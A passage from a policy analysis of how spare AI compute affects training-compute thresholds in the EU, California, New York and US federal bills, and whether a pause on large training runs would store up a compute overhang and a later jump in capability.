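| One cluster at 40% MFU | 35 hours |
| One cluster at 11% MFU, the figure leaked from xAI | 5 days |
| One cluster at 40% MFU, free for 7 hours a night | 5 nights |
| 100 separate clusters of 2,000 chips | 146 days |
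| 25,000 separate servers of 8 chips | 100 years |

The last two rows assume 40% MFU and a different model on each cluster or server. If the 100 clusters each trained a model for 30 days, they would do the same total arithmetic as the single cluster, but no model would be trained with much more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Low-communication training could join some of these clusters, but the largest run over the internet by March 2026 used only about 340 H100e. Joining thousands of servers that belong to different companies would be much harder and more visible. Many idle chips could not take part. Between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100e were probably not yet running at the end of 2025, so the idle 1% might consist entirely of chips still in boxes.

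The 40% is also optimistic. Denain and Wu use ranges from 1% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing share of training. At 10%, the 200,000 chips would need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The calculation applies much better to a surplus like Colossus 1, which had about 250,000 H100e under one owner. Even at 11% MFU, that site could have taken a model past 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Idle chips in Chinese data centers or in companies' cloud accounts add up to a similar number or more, but they don't pose the same problem for the thresholds.

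### More models above a fixed line

If spare compute reliably went into larger training runs, the number of models above each threshold would grow quickly. If the compute used per run triples every year, it grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about two years.

Forecasters already expect rapid growth in the number of models above the thresholds. One analysis, cited by JD Supra, projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The two forecasts are reasonably consistent.

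The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP so far is less certain because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) also gives over 30 for May 2026, but that figure is secondhand and probably out of date. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would cross the threshold in the coming months.

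Kumar and Manning's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a surplus would add. The middle of their range is about 2.2 times as high for 10^25 FLOP as for 10^26, so making every run ten times as large would multiply the count above 10^26 by about 2.2. If the same pattern holds for smaller changes, a surplus that made every run 20% larger would raise the count by only

2.2^(log₁₀ 1.2) − 1 ≈ 6%

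A developer might make its final run 4.3 times as large by putting its whole surplus into it. If runs grew by that much, the count would rise by about 65%. Ordinary spare capacity would therefore matter much less to regulators than the growth companies have already planned.

Many of the additional models will come from companies behind the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. When compute gets cheaper or algorithms improve, more companies can afford a given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. The companies that spend the most also get more for their money, which it calls the performance effect, so they usually discover new capabilities first. A surplus that halves the price of renting compute has both effects, because it doubles the amount every renter can afford.

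Followers can also save on research. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, whose answers MiniMax could use to train its own models. A company that learns this way may reach last year's frontier with much less compute than the leader needed. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains appear mainly in large training runs, so followers with small clusters may benefit less than one would expect from Pilz and colleagues' argument.

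If regulators have too few people to examine hundreds of models, they could raise the compute threshold or tie it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered setting it at one-tenth of that run, which would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Developers would find this rule harder to plan for, because a competitor's run could move the threshold while their own model was still training. The rule would also exempt the kinds of models that had seemed alarming two years earlier, even though the passage of time doesn't make them safer. To address this, Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defenses against it.

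The EU Act requires the Commission to update the Act's threshold when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more ordinary models will exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models below it can be more capable. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the Act's text was still 10^25 at the end of July.

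The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the regulator raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, according to a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The power to raise them would help if spare compute went mostly to training. If it went to research that made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower them.

### More capability below the line

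Ord argues that a rapid rise in the inference used by deployed models would derail governance through training-compute thresholds. With enough inference, a model trained below the threshold could do what previously took a model trained above it. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, ten times the compute per answer can replace ten times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then need five times as much compute per answer to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP. That would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but a company with spare chips could easily do it for a few important tasks.

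The amounts of inference involved can be very small by the standard of the thresholds. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, an assumed figure, the writing took

2 × 10^12 × 1.3 × 10^11 = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 3% of the EU threshold. The agents also used compute to read each other's work, but this would have to be many times the amount above to bring the total near the threshold. Adding inference FLOP one-for-one to the legal count would therefore do little to identify results like this one.

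The model that did this work came from one of the leading developers and was almost certainly above the thresholds already. Using spare compute for inference undermines the law most when a company starts with a model just below the thresholds. When the model is far above them, the problem is instead that the developer can use spare compute to run ten thousand agents rather than ten without changing its legal status.

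Ord expects the effects to be more ambiguous if developers use the extra inference within training. For example, a developer might let a model work for a long time on many problems, then train its next model to give the same answers quickly. The EU would count the compute that generated those answers. In this case the threshold could cover spare inference better than its critics expect, if the developer keeps accurate records.

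Even less of the compute used for experiments is counted, and experiments use far more research compute than final training runs do. Suppose a developer uses spare chips to find a method that halves the compute needed to train a model. Its next model could match an older one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP using only 7.5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^25 in a little over two years.

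DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The reinforcement learning probably added too little compute to put R1 over the threshold. The Commission could have classified such a model by its capabilities, but its FLOP count would not have drawn attention to it.

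Hooker predicted this kind of failure in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing because better data, longer reasoning and access to tools all improve models without much additional training. The paper recommends thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. Later events have mostly supported the criticism of fixed thresholds, but they give less support for abandoning compute as a measure, since the developers with the most compute still make the most capable models.

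### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and use other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. A developer can estimate training FLOP before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Measuring compute is also cheap, and outsiders can partly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

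A high threshold also spares small companies. At 40% MFU, 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $190 million at October's rent of $2.74 an hour. A company with idle chips under a take-or-pay contract could do the same run for little extra money. But only a company that already pays for an enormous number of chips can have that many idle, and the threshold should cover such companies.

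When a legal threshold on training compute serves as a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than examining a harmless one. If crossing the threshold only triggers a report, a few dozen unnecessary reports are a small burden on society, but a missed model goes unexamined unless someone notices it another way. Spare compute makes misses more likely when it goes to experiments and inference, so how much a regulator can rely on the filter depends partly on whether the surplus flows into final training runs.

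The EU law comes closest to Heim and Koessler's design because it lets the Commission act on a model's capability even when its training FLOP count is below the threshold. California's law grants no such power, though it acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Rules that count chips, money or capability

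Other rules would notice spare compute at different moments:

| What triggers the duty | When an idle chip counts | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a cluster | From the moment it is running in a large cluster | Scattered chips, and what the chips are doing |
| Use of a cloud service | When a customer rents it | Chips that developers own |
| A company's spending | When the company pays for it as part of AI development | Cheap compute and efficient newcomers |
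| A model's test results | Never directly | Models that nobody has tested |

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, included a rule of the first kind, which required companies to report any cluster that was in a single data center, had fast internal connections, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. Colossus 1 would have met this threshold even with every chip idle.

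A rule like this gives the government a list of places where a large run could happen, before anyone decides to start one. The list would have at most 400 clusters, even if every H100e sold through 2025 were in a cluster of the minimum size. But it would not show which clusters were being used for training and which for serving customers. The order also counted only chips in one data center, so a company could have joined several smaller sites without reporting any of them.

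Cloud companies know more about how long each customer uses their chips. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down the training of an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53 left out these requirements. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies keep records on their customers and help regulators verify what developers report.

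Chip-hours alone can rule out a very large training run. Even at its full 8-bit speed, an H100 would need 14 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. A customer that has rented fewer hours than that from all its suppliers cannot have crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold on rented H100s. A regulator would have to combine the suppliers' records, since a customer could split a project among several of them, and would still know little about chips the customer owns.

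Heavy use proves much less. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, it got enough chips for about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training a month at 40% MFU, but it announced the deal as a way to serve customers. To tell training from serving, a cloud company would need to examine network traffic or power use, and a lot of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary inference. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would be more direct evidence, if someone could verify them.

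Rules based on a company's spending avoid the need to classify every computing job. Ball's draft statute defines AI research spending to include researchers' pay, data and outside services as well as compute, so experiments and failed models count as much as the final run. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but probably not the much smaller MiniMax and Z.ai.

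The FRONTIER Act uses a company's AI spending, together with its revenue, to define a large developer, according to BillTrack50. The bill's text, published by the Office of Lori Trahan, covers spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, including costs that a company spreads over several years. Spare chips complicate the accounting because a developer can move chips it has already paid for from serving customers to research without changing its total spending. Its research spending rises only if it also assigns the cost of those chips to research.

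Revenue alone would be a poor guide to where surplus compute goes. Z.ai, for example, put nearly all its compute spending into research in early 2025 while earning far less than $500 million. California would exempt a company with such low revenue from its strictest duties, even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. In 2026, New York replaced a definition based on compute with the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

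New York's original bill also had a cost test that a chip surplus could have weakened. The New York State Senate's text covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if their training compute cost more than $100 million at published cloud prices. At October's median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, a run just above 10^26 FLOP would cost about $250 million. If a surplus pushed the price below $1.42, the same run would cost less than $100 million, and this part of the bill would not cover it. In October 2025, one-year contracts for H100s were only 28 cents above that price.

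Capability tests can detect improvement from any source, so they are the best fit when spare compute goes to experiments. But it is difficult to choose which models to test. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make government testing mandatory above a compute threshold, so which models must be tested would still depend on compute.

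Testers also need to use enough inference compute. A tester who gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task may see only failures, while a company with the compute for 1,000 attempts may see the model succeed. Test results therefore depend partly on how much spare compute the tester has, and a developer that later doubles its inference capacity may have to repeat the test.

California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether the state should change its definitions. Under the law, it should prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate a model's FLOP count before training but can't easily test its capabilities then, so the department has a reason to keep a compute threshold even if it concludes that more of the danger now comes from models below it.

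## What spare compute means for the claim that a pause stores up a jump in capability

A law could stop developers from training larger models for a time. Opponents of such a pause often warn of a compute overhang, in which chips would keep accumulating and developers might use them to make up the lost progress within months of resuming. The size of the overhang would depend on how the chips are used during the pause.

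### What people mean by compute overhang

In March 2023, *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposed that people stop using the term or define it every time. Its author had asked friends what the term meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers that idea useless because, with good enough methods, a developer could train such an AI on very little hardware. Three other meanings are more relevant to a pause.

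In the oldest sense of "overhang", the hardware is already there when a better algorithm is found. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) describes a conversation with Carl Shulman about whether hardware or software would hold AI back. If software is the obstacle, chips keep improving while researchers work on the algorithms, so the first human-level AI arrives when there is far more hardware than it needs. Its makers could run it very fast or in many copies, and progress could be sudden. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI uses nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further progress requires more chips. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives a similar definition, in which new algorithms use existing chips far more efficiently.

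Other people use "overhang" to mean that running a model takes so little compute that a developer can run many copies as soon as the model exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term this way. This can happen without a sudden advance in algorithms, because training a model takes much more compute than running it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

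The same calculation gives a much smaller number for a recent model. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text, so the compute used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For DeepSeek's V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens, enough for 35,000 copies to generate 40 tokens a second for a year. Running many copies is therefore already possible, and OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. AI Impacts considers this meaning less useful for decisions, since small changes in the ratio of training to inference compute would make little difference.

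Debates about a pause mostly concern unused room for larger training runs. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) is an early statement of this idea. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $40 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times as large within months. Nine months later, no company had announced a run close to that size. The money was available, but Jones had also listed possible obstacles, including the difficulty of connecting 500,000 chips and the limited number of chips on sale.

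Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the idea in February 2023 to argue for developing AI sooner. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it. Some readers were confused, because developers would still have plenty of room to train larger models if advanced AI arrived soon. Another suggested that Altman was thinking of better hardware, since after a ten-year delay a small cluster or even a laptop might run such an AI.

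*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out that Altman's plans to expand chip production seemed to contradict this argument. In a later comment on the essay, its author noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The criticism is strongest if overhang means the number of copies a developer could run, because more chips don't leave unused room for training if training runs grow just as fast.

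### The steps from a pause to a jump

People still warn about an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that if countries agree to keep some of their chips out of use, AI could advance extremely quickly once the deal lapses. The paper also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

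The argument has four steps:

1. Developers stop training larger models.
2. The stock of AI chips keeps growing.
3. Frontier developers can get those chips when the pause ends.
4. They use the chips at once for much larger training runs, which produce much more capable models.

A pause, by definition, stops larger training runs. For the stock of chips to keep growing, someone has to use the new ones, because few companies would keep buying chips that earned nothing. Only the last step of the claim, the jump in capability, requires frontier developers to use spare compute to build more capable systems.

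If customers pay more to use chips during the pause, companies will build more of them, but it will also cost a developer more to take those chips back for training. Idle chips would be easy to redirect, but nobody would have much reason to keep buying more. The claim that a pause stores up a jump in capability is strongest if customers use the chips during the pause and developers can still move them to training quickly.

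### A two-year pause

Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Suppose the rate would have stayed at four without a pause, and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace of recent chip sales. Over two years,

growth in training runs without a pause = 4² = 16

growth in the chip stock = 2.5² = 6.25

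A developer that keeps the same share of the world's chips, and uses the same fraction of them for its final run, can therefore resume with a run 6.25 times as large as its last one. This big jump would have taken only 1.3 years at the old rate. To return to the trend at once, the developer has to multiply its share by 16 / 6.25 = 2.56.

| Growth in the chip stock per year | Size of the first run after the pause, at an unchanged share | Rise in share needed to reach the trend | Years of growth in training compute recovered, out of 2 |
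|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, as in 2025 | 9 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 |
| 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 2.56 times | 1.3 |
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 7.1 times | 0.6 |

The bottom row shows what happens if the pause discourages investment in chips. Annual sales would only have to stop growing for the total sold to grow about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expected about 60 million H100e to have been sold by the end of 2026, 40 million of them that year. If sales stayed at 40 million a year, the total would reach 140 million two years later, 2.3 times as many.

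A developer can raise its share by obtaining more of the world's chips or by using more of its own for the final training run. If it normally uses 6% of its compute for that run and chips grow 2.5-fold a year, raising this to 15% would be enough, and it could do that without buying anything extra. If chips grow 1.5-fold a year, it would need 43%, which would leave far less for customers and experiments during the months of training.

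The trend behind the 16-fold figure is doubtful for longer pauses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year from a 20% share while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have 51% after two years and an impossible 131% after four. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts that growth in training compute will eventually slow. If training runs would have grown only as fast as the chip stock without a pause, a developer could return to the trend without raising its share of the stock, and the jump after a two-year pause would still be 6.25-fold.

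### What the chips would do during the pause

One objection is that a pause would slow chip production. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) argues that companies would invest less in better chips, new factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* adds that even a temporary ban would make investors doubt AI companies' promises. Venture capital might return quickly once the ban ended, but people who had changed careers would take longer to replace.

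Readers of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replied that people would still want chips for video games and for running existing AI models, and that companies' commitments would delay any cut in chip research by several years. This reply has become stronger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

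How much chip demand falls also depends on what the pause forbids. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a ban on larger runs would directly remove a small part of its demand. A ban on all capability research would remove much more. At Anthropic, research probably used most of the compute in early 2026. Even the narrower ban could reduce investment a good deal if investors had been counting on better models.

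If chips do keep arriving, developers may use them to serve customers and then be reluctant to take them back. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and it spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. At the same average rate, moving a tenth of that compute from customers to training would cost almost $7 billion in revenue for the quarter. The real loss would be smaller because Anthropic would cut the least valuable use first.

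A developer whose fleet is growing quickly can use new chips for a catch-up run without taking any from existing users. At 2.5-fold growth a year, its compute rises by about 26% in three months, so a run that needs 15% of its compute could use one quarter's deliveries alone. At 1.5-fold growth, a quarter's deliveries add only 11%, and the run would need 43% of its compute. The developer would have to wait most of a year for enough new chips or take some from customers. During a shortage, it would also be tempted to give the new chips to waiting customers.

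Old chips lose value during a pause and some wear out, but this makes little difference if the stock is growing fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips from before the pause make up 16% of the total after two years. Even if all of them were worthless, the remaining stock would be 5.25 times as large as at the start. At 1.5-fold growth a year, they make up 44%, and the stock without them would be only 1.25 times as large as at the start. Depreciation therefore weakens the case for a jump mainly when the pause has already slowed chip production. High rents for four-year-old H100s in 2026 suggest that two-year-old chips would still be worth using.

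### How quickly developers could use the chips

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) asks whether a developer that resumes training would catch up with the old trend or continue at the old rate from where it stopped. It suggests imagining a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4, and asking how much weaker than GPT-4 it would have been. If it would have been much weaker, progress depends heavily on what developers learn between large runs, and extra chips can't replace that experience.

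Suppose a developer needs to train and study a model with four times its previous compute before it can make good use of 16 times as much, and each round takes six months. Catching up after a pause then takes a year instead of a few weeks, though that is still twice as fast as normal. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that many inputs to AI progress depend on earlier steps, so working through them may take nearly as long after a pause as without one. OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5 shows what can go wrong when a developer scales up a run before solving all the problems of training at that size.

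Developers also hesitate to spend large sums on uncertain results. Epoch AI gives the example of GATE, an economic model in which the recommended immediate investment in AI is $25 trillion. No company or government has come close to investing that much. A developer returning from a two-year pause would have even less recent evidence about how well its largest run would go. But competition would push it to spend anyway, since a cautious developer could lose its lead to one that took the risk.

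Developers could prepare during the pause by continuing research on smaller models. One reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated what might happen after three years. If chips improved fourfold a year, algorithms kept pace and spending doubled each year, the next large run would have

4³ × 4³ × 2³ ≈ 33,000

times the effective compute of the last. This number exaggerates the effect of the pause, because the same trends would have produced the same growth without one. The calculation also assumes a new generation of gaming chips every year, while Nvidia has released one roughly every two years.

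Another reader suggested that if only the largest runs stopped, companies behind the frontier could catch up with the leaders' knowledge. More developers would then be ready for a large run when the pause ended, and each would have reason to hurry. AI Impacts is more skeptical that a pause would speed up other research, because leading developers already want better algorithms and people working on larger runs probably couldn't easily switch to finding them.

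Experiments on small models may also miss the ideas that help most at large scale, such as replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. That objection is weaker during a pause that limits only the largest training runs, because the compute for experiments would keep growing.

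Pausing would also interrupt several processes that speed up AI development. Better models help researchers work faster, bring in revenue, attract talented staff and generate useful data. AI Impacts concludes that losing these benefits makes a full catch-up less realistic. This argument was stronger by 2026, because AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading developers. Existing models could continue that work during a pause, but they wouldn't improve as quickly.

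The history of other technologies offers little evidence that progress jumps after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that stopped for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during that time, and once a car used one, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to the old trend.

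The post argues that AI differs from racing cars because it accounts for much of the demand for its own chips, whereas racing cars had no effect on the market for jet engines. But if only large training runs stopped, ordinary AI services could still support chip development, much as aircraft supported jet engine development. The lack of other examples of an overhang is only weak evidence against one in AI, since few governments have stopped progress in a technology for years and then fully lifted the ban.

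### Has the overhang become a shortage?

In May 2026, Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts that AI had gone from a compute overhang to a compute crunch. The overhang was the world's unused ability to make and use AI. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch production to AI chips, vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Newman expects the overhang to shrink, and cites a forecast that AI will use 69% of the world's production of DRAM, a common type of computer memory, in 2027.

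Rising chip rents and usage limits support the claim of a shortage, but developers could still have room for larger training runs. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could outbid some other users, although that would be expensive, and many of the chips are in small clusters or used for other companies' products.

A developer that uses 6% of its compute for its final training run could also, on paper, make that run about 16 times as large by stopping all its other work. That increase equals two years of growth at the old rate, and it doesn't require a pause. The developer doesn't do this because it would lose its customers and its research.

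The largest training run can therefore use far less than the available compute for years. A pause would cause a jump only if it made training more valuable relative to other uses of compute. This might happen if two years of research had produced many untested ideas, or if every developer feared that a competitor would move first. High demand during the shortage brings in money for more chips, but it also raises the price of using those chips for training.

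### How a pause ends

An overhang is dangerous only if developers can suddenly use it. AI Impacts says a limit on training might end abruptly if a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because a foreign rival has moved ahead. Some developers might also evade the limit. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* argues that a sudden end is unlikely because temporary rules often become permanent or give way to milder ones. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments on recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar Conference in 1975.

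A government could also raise the limit gradually, as AI Impacts suggests. Suppose training runs are 16-fold below the trend when the pause ends, and the trend continues to grow fourfold a year. If the limit rises eightfold a year, the gap halves each year and takes four years to close. If it rises only fourfold a year, training never catches up. With a gradual limit, the number of spare chips matters much less, as long as the government can enforce the limit.

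Whether a fast catch-up is worse than no pause is a separate question. If developers stop for two years and then make two years of progress in six months, they reach a given capability half a year later, but have only six months instead of two years to work with the models in between. That would be a bad trade if safety research depends mostly on access to those models. It might be acceptable if existing models are good enough for most of that research, or if governments mainly need time to prepare.

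*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that the loss of time is serious only if the catch-up is much faster than the normal takeoff. If takeoff would have lasted only about two years, developers would have to catch up within months, or a year at most, for much time to be lost. The essay considers that unlikely.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reaches a more surprising result: in its model, an early pause can reduce risk precisely because developers move faster afterward. Each month with a dangerous system carries some chance of catastrophe, so

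change in risk = risk during the pause − risk avoided by passing later stages faster

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-year pause holds AI at a level where the risk is 0.1% a month, which adds 1.2 percentage points of risk. The later stages would have taken 18 months at 0.5% a month, but with more compute they take 12. The six months saved avoid 3 points, so the total risk falls by 1.8 points. A later pause is worse because it holds a more dangerous model in place and leaves fewer stages to speed up. In the paper's own calculation, the two effects cancel for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

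This result depends on the model's assumption that doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly risk from each new step, so the total risk of each step stays the same. People worried about overhang would reject that assumption. If hurrying makes developers test less or leaves no time to fix mistakes, the monthly risk could more than double, and a rapid catch-up could make the pause harmful.

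### Limiting chips as well as training

Most proposals for a pause concern training. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), for example, suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used to create new models. A limit on chips would reduce the compute available when the pause ends. Another reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* favored delaying new chip factories, because a company can't make up a five-year delay in a factory the way it can with software. Sandberg had mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvements in 2010, but asked who would want to do that.

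The table compares how much ordinary progress developers could recover in their first large run after a two-year pause, if they kept the same share of the world's chips. It assumes that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and, following a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months.

| What the pause limits | Chips grow 2.5 times a year | Chips grow 1.5 times a year | No new chips |
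|---|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| All research as well | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | None |

In these calculations, stopping research reduces the jump about as much as stopping chip production. A pause that limits only large training runs leaves by far the largest jump, and it is also the kind of pause that is easiest to imagine governments agreeing on.

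The figures in the top row are probably too high, because algorithms are unlikely to improve at the usual rate if compute grows more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of tasks that AI can complete grows with compute. Algorithms in the model improve, in the long run, at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of task length. By this rule, the 1.6 years in the table falls to 1.3, and with no new chips the 0.9 years would shrink toward zero as the pause went on.

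Limiting chips would also make a limit on training easier to enforce. AI Impacts notes that monitoring training runs above a fixed size gets harder as total compute grows. A secret project with 200,000 H100s would have needed 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If the stock reached 60 million at the end of 2026 and then grew 2.5-fold a year, the same project would need only 0.05% of it by the end of 2028.

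More chips would also give inspectors less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which compute keeps growing. It assumes that a developer behind the leader would initially need 12 months to catch up. In the model, this falls to 5.7 months after 24 months of full compliance. An agreement that relied on inspectors to detect cheating within six months would be safe at first but not after two years. The catch-up time would shrink from any starting point as long as more compute speeds up the work.

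The main disadvantage of a chip limit is that it would affect everyone who uses AI. Customers already faced usage limits in 2026, and a halt in production would raise prices for hospitals and small companies as well as for frontier developers. It also wouldn't affect the chips already in data centers, which are enough for training runs much larger than today's if a developer diverts them from other work. But most of the world's advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch than if they had to check every data center.
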